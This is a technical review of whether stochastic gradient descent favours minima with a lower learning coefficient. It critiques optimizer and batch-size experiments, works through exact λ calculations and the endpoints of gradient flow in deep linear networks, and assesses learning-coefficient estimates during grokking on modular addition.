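*Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning* (Zhang, Saxe and colleagues, 2018) compared SGD with gradient descent without noise and with a Langevin method, whose noise had the same strength as SGD's for each parameter but no correlations between parameters. Each method trained a network of 1,320 parameters, from 50 random starts, to tell aeroplanes from cars in 500 small images, few enough for the network to fit all of them.

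SGD ended at wider minima on average than either alternative. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its noise, which is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most steeply and so tends to push a run out of a narrow basin. In Corlouer and Mace's experiments, some runs escaped from the sharper of two minima for a similar reason.

This is evidence that noise affects which minima SGD reaches, because all three methods reached zero training error. But Zhang and colleagues measured width from the logarithms of the Hessian's eigenvalues, and about 10% of the eigenvalues were slightly negative, possibly because of numerical error. They therefore discarded every eigenvalue smaller in magnitude than the most negative one, which removed the nearly flat directions that can lower λ. The result supports a preference for low curvature but does not show whether the endpoints also had lower λ.

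### Optimizers compared by their coefficient estimates

The posterior does not depend on the optimizer. If two optimizers reach the various kinds of minima in different proportions, at most one can match the posterior's proportions. Two experiments have tested for such differences using estimates of the learning coefficient.

Lau and colleagues compared SGD with entropy-SGD, a method designed to minimise both the loss and the free energy of the neighbourhood around the current weights. They trained a ReLU network with 1.9 million parameters on the 60,000 MNIST training images, 80 times with each optimizer. Each run lasted 200 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.01, momentum of 0.9 and batches of 512.

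The learning coefficient estimates were around 1,000 for both optimizers and varied little between runs, but they were lower for entropy-SGD. This is expected, since entropy-SGD optimizes almost the same quantity that the estimator measures. The difference also suggests that more degenerate solutions were available and that plain SGD did not find them.

That conclusion depends on the two sets of solutions having nearly equal losses. Lau and colleagues do not report the losses. They chose the number of epochs so that the training error would fall below 0.01%, but networks with the same error can have different losses. With 60,000 examples, a loss difference of 0.001 changes the log odds by 60, as much as a difference of about 5.5 in λ.

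Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, studied natural gradient descent (NGD), which rescales each step according to the curvature of the loss:

w ← w − η · F⁻¹ · ∇L

F is the Fisher matrix, which matches the Hessian at a minimum if the model fits the data distribution. Its inverse makes steps shorter in steep directions and longer in flat ones. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to F prevents extremely long steps, and a larger multiple makes NGD more like SGD.

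The experiments used fully connected and convolutional networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In the main comparison, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, NGD gave higher estimates of the learning coefficient than SGD for networks of various sizes with one or two hidden layers. Adding less of the identity matrix raised the NGD estimates further. The sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues was also higher for NGD, so its solutions were sharper as well as apparently less degenerate.

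In another experiment, Saghir and colleagues trained a network with SGD until the loss had dropped and the estimated learning coefficient had levelled off, then continued from the same weights with either SGD or NGD. With NGD, the estimate often rose, and it rose faster at higher learning rates. With SGD, it stayed level or rose more slowly. Because both branches shared a starting point, initialization cannot explain the difference.

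Saghir and colleagues did not report matching the losses either, and one of their controls suggests that the network had not yet reached a minimum when they switched optimizers. When they raised the SGD learning rate instead, the learning coefficient estimate did not rise, but the training loss fell sharply. A remaining slope lowers the estimate, so part of the rise under NGD could reflect progress towards a minimum. The experiment shows that the two optimizers follow different paths, but not that they reach minima of equal loss with different λ.

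The choice of optimizer can also affect which function a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) trained transformers on five versions of a task and tested them on a sixth. The network trained with SGD succeeded on the unseen version, while the one trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, did not. The paper argues that Adam also loses some of plain gradient descent's bias towards simple solutions. If so, evidence about SGD may not apply to the optimizers used for large language models.

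### Learning rate and batch size

A higher learning rate and a smaller batch both make SGD noisier, and many researchers summarise their joint effect by the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/B. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* reports that the strength of the random motion is roughly proportional to this ratio. The MNIST results of Mingard and colleagues with Adam also fit this summary fairly well. Multiplying the learning rate by four at a batch size of 512 reduced the test error from 2.67% to 2.14%, close to the 2.20% at a batch size of 128. But the opposite trend with squared error shows that a higher ratio does not always improve generalisation.

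Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2 and batch sizes from 16 to 1,024. Noisier training was associated with lower estimates of the learning coefficient, with and without momentum. The experiments did not control for curvature, which is a serious problem given the sampler settings.

A direction with curvature h should contribute 1/2 to the estimate, but the pull towards the endpoint reduces that contribution, and a short chain reduces it further. After t steps, the sampler recovers on average the fraction

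nβh / (nβh + γ) · (1 − e^(−εt·(nβh + γ)))

The second factor is the effect of stopping before the chain has spread out fully. With the settings that Lau and colleagues report, the fractions by the end of a chain are:

| Curvature h | ResNet18, learning-rate runs (γ = 1, 3,000 steps) | MNIST, SGD and entropy-SGD (γ = 100, 400 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 78% |
| 0.01 | 3% | 16% |

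In the ResNet18 runs, a shallow direction therefore contributes to the estimate of λ roughly in proportion to its curvature. Higher learning rates tend to favour flatter solutions, and if they make many such directions shallower, the estimate falls even if λ stays the same. Real networks are not purely quadratic, so this proportionality is only a guide.

More recent work on learning rate and batch size has mostly measured the Hessian rather than λ. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) describes it as known that large batches lead to sharper regions and high learning rates lead to flatter solutions. Its own batch-size experiments adjust the number of steps so that every run processes the same number of examples.

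Lau and colleagues trained at every batch size for 100,000 steps, so the networks with batches of 1,024 processed 64 times as many examples as those with batches of 16. The small-batch runs may have been further from convergence, which would also lower their estimates. If every run processed the same number of examples, the large-batch runs would take far fewer steps and might be the ones further from convergence. A fairer comparison would continue each run until its loss and gradient reached the same small values before estimating λ.

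## Deep linear networks

For deep linear networks, researchers can list the minima a training run could reach, with the exact λ of each. The experiments on optimizers and learning rates lacked such a list. For small deep linear networks, researchers can also calculate how often training ends at each kind of minimum.

A deep linear network is a product of weight matrices:

f(x) = W_L · … · W_2 · W_1 · x

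Its loss is not a simple bowl, because the weights multiply each other. Suppose the correct output is M·x for a fixed matrix M, and the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1. Up to a constant, the population loss is then

L = ½ · ‖W_L · … · W_1 − M‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of a matrix's entries. At every global minimum the product equals M, so all of these minima compute the same function on every input. That is the situation in which the Bayesian prediction applies most cleanly.

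### The exact formula

Aoyagi and Watanabe computed the learning coefficient λ for linear networks with one hidden layer in 2005, and Aoyagi extended the result to any depth in 2024. *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) restates the formula and adds bias terms to every layer. Together, the bias terms raise λ by 1/2 per output.

Let r be the rank of M, and subtract r from the width of every layer, including the input and the output. Call the results the spare widths. The formula uses only the smaller ones, ℓ + 1 of them, with sum S and sum of squares Q. A spare width belongs to this group if ℓ times that width is at most S. Then

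λ = ½·r·(inputs + outputs − r) + S²/(4ℓ) − Q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

where a is the whole number from 1 to ℓ that differs from S by a multiple of ℓ. The multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1.

The set of minima consists of several pieces, often of different dimensions. The codimension of a piece is the number of independent directions that lead off it. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, compared Aoyagi's formula with their own count of dimensions and found that λ is half the codimension of the largest piece. For a general loss, λ can be smaller than half the codimension, as it is when the loss rises like a fourth power. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi therefore call deep linear networks "mildly singular".

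Depth makes these networks very degenerate. With 100 units in every layer and a target of zero, a two-layer network has 20,000 parameters and λ = 3,750. A ten-layer network has 100,000 parameters, but its λ is only 2,750. Beyond 100 layers, λ stays at 2,525.

Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the minima. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect λ to equal half the codimension at each individual minimum too, but they leave the proof to later work. If they are right, many networks have minima with different values of λ, so SGD could prefer some over others. For example, with layer widths 5, 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 and a target of zero, the set of minima has five pieces of codimension 19 and many of higher codimension. But if M has the largest rank that the narrowest layer allows, the minima form one smooth set and λ is the same everywhere on it.

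### A case with two values of λ

This example uses a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and a target that is always zero. If the first weight matrix is A and the second is B, the loss is ½‖BA‖², and there are eight parameters. For 2×2 matrices, zero is the only target for which λ varies between minima. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi list the pieces of this set of minima and their codimensions. The rest of the example is a new, unpublished calculation.

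The product BA is zero when A is invertible and B = 0. Near such a point, ‖BA‖² lies between two constant multiples of ‖B‖², which is a sum of four squares, so λ = 4/2 = 2. By symmetry, λ is also 2 where B is invertible and A = 0.

The product can also be zero when both matrices have rank one. Setting BA to zero gives four equations, one per entry, but three of them imply the fourth. Suppose the first column of A and the second row of B are not zero. Two equations require B to send A's first column to zero, and a third requires B's second row to be perpendicular to A's second column. Both columns of A are then perpendicular to B's second row, so in two dimensions they are parallel, and B sends the second column to zero as well. Near such a point, the loss behaves like a sum of three squares, so λ = 3/2.

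The remaining minima, where one matrix is zero and the other is not invertible, also have λ = 3/2. Aoyagi's formula gives the same lowest value, with m = 1. Furman and Lau's caution about calibrating the estimator against that value applies here, because a perfect estimate at a minimum where A is invertible would be 2, not 3/2.

All these minima form one connected set. Starting from a minimum where A is invertible and B = 0, one can reduce A to rank one and then let B grow without raising the loss. Drift along the set could therefore lower λ.

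### The starting point decides

Consider gradient flow first, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no noise:

dA/dt = −BᵀBA

dB/dt = −BAAᵀ

Here ᵀ marks the transpose. Gradient flow can stop only at a global minimum, because if BᵀBA = 0, then AᵀBᵀBA = 0, and the diagonal entries of that matrix add up to ‖BA‖², so ‖BA‖² = 0. The sum of the squared weights never increases, so the weights stay bounded, and a bounded gradient flow on a polynomial loss converges to a single point.

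To see which point, define

D = AAᵀ − BᵀB

Both AAᵀ and BᵀB change at the rate −(BᵀBAAᵀ + AAᵀBᵀB), so their difference D = AAᵀ − BᵀB stays constant. At the endpoint BA = 0, so AAᵀ and BᵀB act on perpendicular directions. The positive part of D is therefore AAᵀ, and the negative part is −BᵀB. The final rank of A is the number of positive eigenvalues of D, and the final rank of B is the number of negative ones, so the initial weights determine the kind of minimum reached.

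If all eight initial weights are independent normal variables with mean zero and equal variance, the outcomes are:

| Eigenvalues of D | Endpoint | λ | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both positive | A invertible, B = 0 | 2 | 10.7% |
| Both negative | A = 0, B invertible | 2 | 10.7% |
| One of each sign | A and B both of rank one | 3/2 | 78.5% |

The shares come from a standard result about random matrices. Let u₁ and u₂ be the eigenvalues of AAᵀ(AAᵀ + BᵀB)⁻¹, which lie between 0 and 1. Their joint density is proportional to

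|u₁ − u₂| / √(u₁(1 − u₁)u₂(1 − u₂))

D has eigenvalues of both signs exactly when one of the u's is above 1/2 and the other is below. Substituting u = (1 + cos φ)/2 turns the probability of this into a ratio of two integrals, 2π/8 = π/4. The remaining 21% or so of runs end at the less degenerate minima.

An experimenter who saw 79% of runs end at the lower λ might conclude that training prefers it. But λ plays no part in the outcome. If A starts with standard deviation p and B with standard deviation q, the same integral gives the share of runs that end at λ = 3/2 as

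(π/4) · 2pq/(p² + q²)

Making one matrix's initial weights twice as large as the other's raises the share at λ = 2 from 21% to 37%. A factor of three raises it to 53%, and a factor of ten to 84%. The loss and its minima are the same in every case. Multiplying all the initial weights by the same factor does not change the share.

Larger matrices make the false impression stronger. With two d×d matrices and a target of zero, a run for which D has k positive eigenvalues ends at a minimum with

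λ = (d² − dk + k²)/2

λ is smallest when half the eigenvalues are positive. With equal initial variances, D is as likely to have k positive eigenvalues as k negative ones, and the eigenvalues of random matrices tend to spread out evenly, so k is usually close to d/2. For d = 10, k is typically between four and six and λ between 37.5 and 38, although some minima have λ = 50. Nearly every run would end close to the lowest possible λ just because of how the eigenvalues of random matrices are distributed.

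A wider hidden layer can also leave only one possible learning coefficient. With two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, D has either two positive eigenvalues and one negative, or one positive and two negative, and both cases lead to λ = 2.

### How the posterior differs

The free-energy formula predicts that the less degenerate minima lose almost all their probability as the size n of the data set grows. The odds of a region of λ = 3/2 minima relative to a similar region of λ = 2 minima grow like √n, provided the λ = 2 region stays a fixed distance away from the more degenerate minima.

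A closer comparison with training is to draw weights from the posterior and find which kind of minimum gradient flow would reach from them. The figures here assume a standard normal prior and targets with errors of variance 1, and they use the population loss in place of the training loss. With no data, the posterior is the prior, so 21% of the samples lead to λ = 2. The share is about 8% at 10,000 examples and falls like n^(−1/4) for large n. This decline is slower than the √n odds suggest because many of the samples that lead to λ = 2 lie close to the boundary between the two kinds.

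Training from random weights drawn from the same prior gives 21% regardless of the number of examples. At 10,000 examples, the gap between 21% and 8% is modest, and an experiment with a few dozen runs could easily miss it.

### What batch noise does to D

SGD takes finite steps on random batches, which could in principle change D. Let G be the gradient of the batch loss with respect to the product BA. One step changes A by −ηBᵀG and B by −ηGAᵀ. Multiplying out gives

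D_new = D + η²·(BᵀGGᵀB − AGᵀGAᵀ)

The terms proportional to η cancel for any batch. If the targets have no errors, G goes to zero as the network fits the data. The number of steps this takes is roughly proportional to 1/η, so the total change in D is roughly proportional to η. At a small learning rate, only runs that start with an eigenvalue of D very close to zero can end at a different kind of minimum, so batch noise leaves the 21% almost unchanged.

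Langevin noise, which is isotropic, would not conserve D. On the λ = 2 minima, Larsson's averaging argument gives the smaller singular value s of the invertible matrix a drift of −2/s, which moves training to the λ = 3/2 minima. (The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions.) In this network, training therefore moves to lower λ with isotropic noise but not with SGD's noise.

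Label noise restores some of that movement to SGD. If the targets contain random errors of variance σ², G is not zero at the minima. With half the squared error as the loss and batches of k examples, the formula above implies that D shrinks on average by a fraction 2η²σ²/k per step. At η = 0.01, σ² = 1 and k = 20, this is one part in 100,000, so D halves in about 70,000 steps. Its eigenvalues shrink in proportion on average, and they keep their signs until the weights are about as small as the noise in them. A run that starts at λ = 2 therefore moves slowly towards the point with all weights zero, where λ is 3/2.

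The same rule explains the runs of Arditi and colleagues on the hyperbola uv = 1, where D is just the number u² − v². Label noise shrinks D to zero, so the runs end at (1, 1) or (−1, −1). This doesn't lower λ, which is 1/2 at every minimum of that network. Label noise balances the layers in both networks, but balancing lowers λ only if the balanced minima are more degenerate than the others.

Balanced solutions can still be better. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) studies a linear model of a d-dimensional target with only κ nonzero entries, in which each coefficient is built from squared weights. SGD with label noise recovers the target from roughly κ·log d examples, while gradient descent from the same kind of start needs a number proportional to d. The time SGD needs grows like 1/η², as does the time D takes to decay.

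Weight decay acts faster. If each step also multiplies every weight by 1 − ηγ, where γ is the decay strength, it multiplies D by (1 − ηγ)². The eigenvalues again shrink in proportion and keep their signs. With a target of zero, the loss plus the penalty has only one minimum, at zero weights. Every run ends there if it continues long enough, so the final λ is 3/2, whichever kind of minimum the run visited first. But the penalty on the weights causes this, and it would push the weights toward zero just as strongly if the point of zero weights were less degenerate.

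### Learning in stages

When the target isn't zero, training usually passes near several saddle points on the way to a minimum. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions. The order in which training passes near these points looks like another preference for simple solutions.

The standard analysis, by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, breaks the target M into *modes*. Each mode pairs an input direction with an output direction and has a strength s, which is a singular value of M. If the initial weights line up with these directions and D is zero, each mode develops independently. In a network with two weight matrices, the amount w of a mode that the network has learned follows

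dw/dt = 2w(s − w)

At first w grows exponentially at a rate proportional to s, then it levels off at s. Suppose two modes have strengths 2 and 0.5 and both start at w = 0.001. The first is half learned at time 1.9 and the second at time 6.2. Between those times, the network computes a rank-one map and the loss hardly changes. Levine notes that the wait before each mode grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, while a mode's strength sets how quickly it rises.

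Gradient flow produces this sequence without any noise. To find out what SGD's noise adds, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives an equation for each mode that includes noise of the right size and direction. The noise in a mode depends on how much of it the network has already learned. Without label noise, it is proportional to

(s − w)² · w^(4(L−1)/L)

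where L is the number of weight matrices. The noise is small at the beginning, peaks when a two-layer network has learned half the mode (60% for four layers), and disappears once the mode is complete. In a six-layer network, SGD learned five modes in the same descending order as gradient descent, but more slowly.

The noise therefore changed the timing of the stages but not their order. The equation doesn't predict the speed of learning accurately, though. In one comparison, SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the equation took about 30. The analysis also can't determine which minimum SGD selects. It assumes balanced weights, which fixes D at zero, but D determined the endpoint in the 2×2 example. It also tracks w, which describes the function the network computes. All the global minima compute the same function, so the final distribution of w is the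 same whether a run ends at a high λ or a low one.

### A coefficient for the plateaus

In the open problem "Opposing staircases", Levine asks whether some version of λ rises as the loss falls from one plateau to the next during training. If so, gradient descent would visit the more degenerate solutions first, much as the posterior favours them when there are few examples.

The first difficulty is that the usual definition of the local learning coefficient doesn't work at a saddle. The coefficient measures how fast the volume of nearby parameters with loss at most ε above the minimum shrinks as ε does. At a saddle, some nearby parameters have lower loss than the saddle itself, and their volume doesn't shrink with ε. Levine suggests taking the parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below, and using the exponent of their volume.

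Under this candidate, the coefficient falls when the network leaves the plateau, which is the opposite of Levine's picture. This happens even in a network with two weights, where the loss is (uv − s)². Near the saddle at u = v = 0, the loss differs from its value there by about −2s·uv. The area where this difference is at most ε shrinks like ε·log(1/ε), so the coefficient, which is the exponent of ε, is 1. At the minima it is 1/2.

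Adding more layers of width one doesn't change this, and neither does using wider matrices in a two-layer network. At each saddle of a two-layer network, the loss rises quadratically in some directions and falls quadratically in others, so the two-sided exponent is always 1 and cannot increase from one plateau to the next. Levine's problem is to find the right invariant, and it remains open because the two-sided exponent is only one proposal.

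Another comparison applies Aoyagi's formula to a target containing only the k strongest modes. For two 10×10 matrices, λ is 37.5 for k = 0, 47 for k = 5 and 50 for k = 10, so it rises with k. But with 20 or more hidden units instead of 10, λ is 50 for every k. Networks of both widths learn their modes one at a time, so a rising λ can't be the reason they learn in stages.

### One-way jumps to lower rank

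SGD with weight decay can also move between separate minima, and in one well-studied case it can move in only one direction. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, study networks with at least three weight matrices that have to fill in the missing entries of a table. They add a penalty of γ times the sum of the squared weights. The cheapest way to build a map with singular values s_i from L matrices then costs

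γ · L · Σ s_i^(2/L)

With two matrices, this penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values, and every local minimum is global. With three, each singular value s adds a penalty proportional to s^(2/3), which rises very steeply from zero. A small singular value therefore adds a large penalty relative to its contribution, and setting it to zero can be a local optimum. This creates separate minima with different ranks, and gradient descent without noise can get stuck at one with a higher rank than is needed to fit the data.

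Wang and Jacot prove that SGD can always jump from there to a lower rank but can never jump back, if γ and the learning rate are small enough. Their argument has two parts:

- SGD picks one known entry of the table at each step. By chance, it may pick entries from the same few columns for a long time. Weight decay then shrinks the weights for the other columns almost to zero, which lowers the rank.
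- In a network with three or more layers, the gradient that would rebuild a small singular value passes through at least two other small factors. It is weaker than the weight decay, so the singular value keeps shrinking.

No posterior behaves like this, because a posterior gives every minimum some probability, so an ideal sampler would move in both directions. Wang and Jacot conclude that Langevin noise is an inadequate model of SGD here. The jumps don't always lead to lower loss either. Given unlimited time, SGD reaches the region of rank one or less from any start, even if fitting the table well requires a higher rank. Wang and Jacot therefore recommend training for long enough to lose the excess rank, but not too long.

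SGD can take extremely long to jump to a lower rank. Wang and Jacot's lower bound on the probability of reaching rank one in a 2×2 problem is (1/2)^T, where T is around 1/(γη) steps, up to constants and logarithms. For γ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, T is about 50 and the bound is about 10^(−15). For γ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, which are closer to ordinary settings, the bound is about 10^(−15,000). In practice, jumps can come much sooner than the bound suggests. With the first pair of settings, a three-layer network with 100 hidden units per layer dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Wang and Jacot then started new runs from different points in this run, using the second pair of settings. Only the runs started after the jump recovered the missing entry.

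In another experiment on a similar table, all five four-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did. The learning rate was 0.25 for most of the run. The proof also assumes that SGD draws each example independently. Most training programs instead shuffle the data and use every example once before repeating any, so a long run of picks from the same columns would have to fit inside one pass.

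The penalty drives these jumps, and the minima have different losses once it is included, so the jumps are not evidence that SGD prefers low λ among minima of equal loss. Lower rank also does not necessarily mean lower λ. If such a network had to match all four entries of a 2×2 table, Aoyagi's formula would give λ = 2 for a target of rank zero, one or two, because the hidden layers are so wide.

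## Modular addition and grokking

A network can fit the training data for modular addition in two ways that behave very differently on new inputs, whereas every global minimum of a deep linear network computes the same function. Researchers know roughly what both modular addition solutions look like.

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 40 + 20 is 7 modulo 53. The network receives two whole numbers a and b from 0 to p − 1 and must output a + b modulo p. For p = 53 there are only 2,809 pairs, so an experimenter can train on some of them, test on all the others, and compute the population loss exactly.

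Power and colleagues found in 2022 that networks trained on part of such a table often generalise very late. Training accuracy reaches 100% early, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stays near chance until it rises abruptly much later. This delayed rise is called *grokking*. Cullen and colleagues propose that grokking is a move from a memorising basin with higher λ to a generalising one with lower λ.

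### Two ways to fit the table

Cullen and colleagues study a network with K hidden units that square their inputs:

f(a, b) = Σ_j v_j · (s_j(a) + t_j(b))²

Hidden unit j has a table s_j with one number for each value of a, and a table t_j with one number for each value of b. It adds the entries for the given a and b, squares the sum and multiplies the result by v_j, a list of p outgoing weights, one for each possible answer. The target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, and the loss is the squared error.

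The network can memorise the training pairs by leaving the tables at their random initial values and adjusting only the outgoing weights. The squared sums then act as K random features of each pair, and fitting the answers is ordinary linear regression. Training on 40% of the pairs gives 1,123 examples. With K = 1,024, each output has nearly as many weights as there are examples, so the regression can fit the examples closely, but the features have no useful relation to addition.

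The generalising solution uses waves. Choose a frequency k and write A = 2πka/p and B = 2πkb/p. Four hidden units are enough to compute

(cos A + cos B)² − (cos A − cos B)² − (sin A + sin B)² + (sin A − sin B)² = 4·cos(A + B)

The result depends only on a + b, and it repeats every p steps, as modular addition requires. Four more units give sin(A + B). From these two waves the outgoing weights can build a score for each answer c,

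cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

which equals 1 when c is correct. Adding the scores for all frequencies from 1 to (p − 1)/2 gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −1/2 for every wrong one. After a shift and a rescaling, the fit is exact on every pair. This construction uses more units than necessary. Levine notes that exact Fourier fits exist with 2p − 1 hidden units, which is 105 for p = 53.

Trained networks find solutions of this kind. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered one from the weights of a small transformer. *Grokking* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) followed a 48-layer transformer as it learned arithmetic modulo 97. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's internal representations of the 97 numbers changed from a disordered cloud to a ring, and their Fourier energy became concentrated in a few frequencies.

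### Formulas for the learning coefficient

For the memorising solution, Cullen and colleagues freeze the tables and count only the outgoing weights. The loss is then quadratic in those weights, and

λ = ½ · p · min(l, K)

where l is the dimension of the space that the random features can span. They bound l from below by 2p − 1. When K is larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², this gives

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

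The derivation assumes that the tables stay at their initial values and that weight decay is close to zero, so that the regression solution is nearly a minimum of the unpenalised loss.

For the generalising solution, all the weights can move. Each unit has 3p weights, but doubling its tables and dividing its outgoing weights by four changes nothing. That leaves 3p − 1 directions per unit that can alter the function. If the directions of all K units are independent,

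λ = K(3p − 1)/2

The formula also requires the network to fit the true function exactly, every unit to have nonzero tables and outgoing weights, and the units to be in general position, meaning that no special relation between them makes their directions overlap. The set of functions the network can represent must have the dimension that this count suggests. Cullen and colleagues call the result a generic reference value and warn that a trained network may have a lower λ.

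### The order comes out reversed

Their main experiment uses p = 53 and K = 1,024. At these values the formulas give:

| Solution | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,783 |
| Memorising, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Generalising | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |

The generalising solution has a higher learning coefficient than the memorising one, which is the opposite of the claim about grokking. Changing the size of the network or the addition table does not change which is higher, because the generalising solution's coefficient is always almost three times the upper bound on the memorising solution's.

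However, the two formulas are not directly comparable. With 1,024 units, random features are linearly independent over the 2,809 pairs, so min(l, K) is 1,024 and the memorising value is exactly 27,136, which is half the number of outgoing weights. The generalising value is half the number of all the weights, minus 512 for the rescalings. The memorising solution looks more degenerate mainly because the calculation for it treats two thirds of its weights as fixed.

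A fair comparison would let every weight move at both solutions. For the training loss, Cooper's method of counting equations gives a rough answer that is not in the paper. The 1,123 examples have 53 outputs each, which gives 59,519 equations. A constant error in each output does not affect the loss, so 53 of these equations drop out. At a typical perfect fit, λ is half the number that remain, or about 29,700, whether the fit memorises or generalises. The two solutions could still differ if the structure of one made some of the equations redundant. The same comparison cannot be made for the population loss, because a memorising solution is not a minimum of it.

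The generalising formula also counts too many directions for this task. Adding a constant to every entry of s_j and subtracting it from every entry of t_j leaves the unit's output unchanged, so each unit has at most 3p − 2 useful directions. The outputs for all pairs are only p³ = 148,877 numbers, so they can't change in the 161,792 independent ways the formula counts. At a typical exact fit, λ can therefore be at most about 74,400, which is lower than 80,896 but still far above 27,136.

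Cullen and colleagues suggest another reason why the generalising value might be lower. The trained network may effectively use only K_eff distinct units, in which case they replace K with K_eff in the formula. The result falls below 27,136 when K_eff is 343 or less, and below 2,783 when it is 35 or less. A K_eff under 343 is plausible, since an exact Fourier fit needs only 105 units.

But the replacement treats the unused units as if they added nothing to λ. Suppose an unused unit has zero outgoing weights and nonzero tables. Moving any of its p outgoing weights changes the network's output, so the unit typically contributes p/2. Adding these contributions to those of the active units gives

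λ = pK/2 + K_eff(2p − 1)/2

as long as the directions remain independent. This exceeds the memorising value for any number of active units. Unused units whose tables have also shrunk to zero could contribute less, but the formula with K_eff does not calculate how much. So the theory has not established that the generalising solution has the lower λ.

### Estimates during training

The experiments might still show a fall in λ that the formulas don't capture. Cullen and colleagues trained the network from 100 random seeds with a learning rate of 0.0001, weight decay of 0.00001 and batches of 128. The standard run lasted 100,000 epochs. At checkpoints, they estimated λ from the training data, using nβ = 30, a pull of strength 5 toward the checkpoint, and three chains, each with 600 draws after 100 discarded steps.

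Training loss fell quickly and training accuracy soon neared its maximum, while validation accuracy stayed low. The estimated learning coefficient rose to a peak during this period, then fell as validation accuracy rose sharply and training accuracy barely changed. The same pattern appeared for other values of p, width, learning rate and weight decay.

Flat training accuracy does not mean that the training loss was constant, and a remaining slope would have lowered the estimate.

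The size of the estimates is also uninformative. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 80,896 would require the loss to rise by about 2,700 on average along the chain, yet a network that outputs zero for every answer has a squared error of only 1 per example. A sampler that stayed near the solution could not produce such an estimate. Cullen and colleagues treat their estimates as meaningful only up to an unknown scale, and test whether the estimates change with p and K as the formula predicts.

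The final estimates did grow linearly with both p and K. But the memorising value, pK/2, does too, so this result cannot confirm that the network has reached a solution described by the generalising formula. Cullen and colleagues infer from the growth with K that a wide network is not just a narrow one with redundant units. That inference is doubtful, because unused units can add to λ. Counting training equations gives a λ that does not depend on K, so if the final fits are typical, the growth with K suggests that the estimates mostly reflect something other than the limit that defines λ.

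### Curvature explains part of the curve

Cullen and colleagues compared the learning coefficient estimate with the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. They approximated the trace with Hutchinson's method, which averages the curvature along random vectors, using 100 vectors. The trace and the estimate moved closely together through grokking, and both peaked before validation accuracy rose. The fall in the estimate that accompanies generalisation could therefore be a fall in curvature.

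After validation accuracy levelled off, the coefficient estimate kept falling and then plateaued, while the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network further while the directions that still mattered became sharper.

This late divergence is the best evidence in the experiment that the estimate measures something different from total curvature, but it doesn't show that λ was falling. A direction can contribute at most 1/2 to the estimate, however steep it is, but its contribution to the trace has no limit. With the sampler settings of Cullen and colleagues and a chain long enough to settle, two directions with curvature 1 together contribute 0.86 to the estimate. If their curvatures change to 3 and 0.1, the trace rises from 2 to 3.1 and the estimate falls to 0.66, although λ is 1 in both cases.

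The role of weight decay depends on the optimizer, which the paper does not name. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.00001, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − 10⁻⁹ at every step. Over 100,000 epochs, or about 900,000 steps, decay alone would shrink the weights by less than 0.1%, which could hardly explain a late simplification. The original version of Adam adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales their sum, so the same setting can have a large effect once the loss gradient is small. Weight decay may well have driven the change if the paper used this optimizer, but then the experiment would be about Adam, not SGD.

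Raising the learning rate shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak of the estimate. Cullen and colleagues measure the delay as the gap between training and validation accuracy, averaged over all epochs, for runs that finish with at least 95% validation accuracy. They interpret the result as a sign that higher learning rates steer training away from regions of high λ, but stress that they have not derived this from the theory. A simpler explanation for the shorter delay may be that a higher learning rate moves a run along the same path in fewer epochs, which would lower the measure even if the learning rate had no influence on which solutions the run visited.

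### Other measurements of grokking

Cullen and colleagues report that Panickssery and Vaintrob had already found similar results in a 2023 hackathon project. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues present another curve in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025). They trained a small network on addition modulo 53 and compared the coefficient estimate with a count of the features in the network's activations.

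To get this count, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. They calculated each feature's share p_i of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares, e^(−Σ p_i log p_i). The count is ten if ten features are equally active, and close to one if a single feature accounts for nearly all the activation.

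The estimated learning coefficient rose at first and then declined smoothly for the rest of training, while the feature count dropped sharply at about epoch 60, exactly when the network began to generalise. The two measures had a correlation of 0.91 over the whole run, and Bereska and colleagues suggest that the feature count works as a measure of complexity. However, two quantities that both decline during a training run can easily be highly correlated, so the difference in timing is more informative. If grokking were a jump between basins with very different λ, one would expect the estimated coefficient to drop abruptly too.

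Zhang, Shen and colleagues tracked a different kind of complexity. They sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by value, replaced each weight with its group number, and cut the resulting table into 4×4 blocks. They scored each block by how rarely small random programs produce it, with a lower score for repeated blocks. The total score stayed high while the network memorised, fell sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and was lowest at the end.

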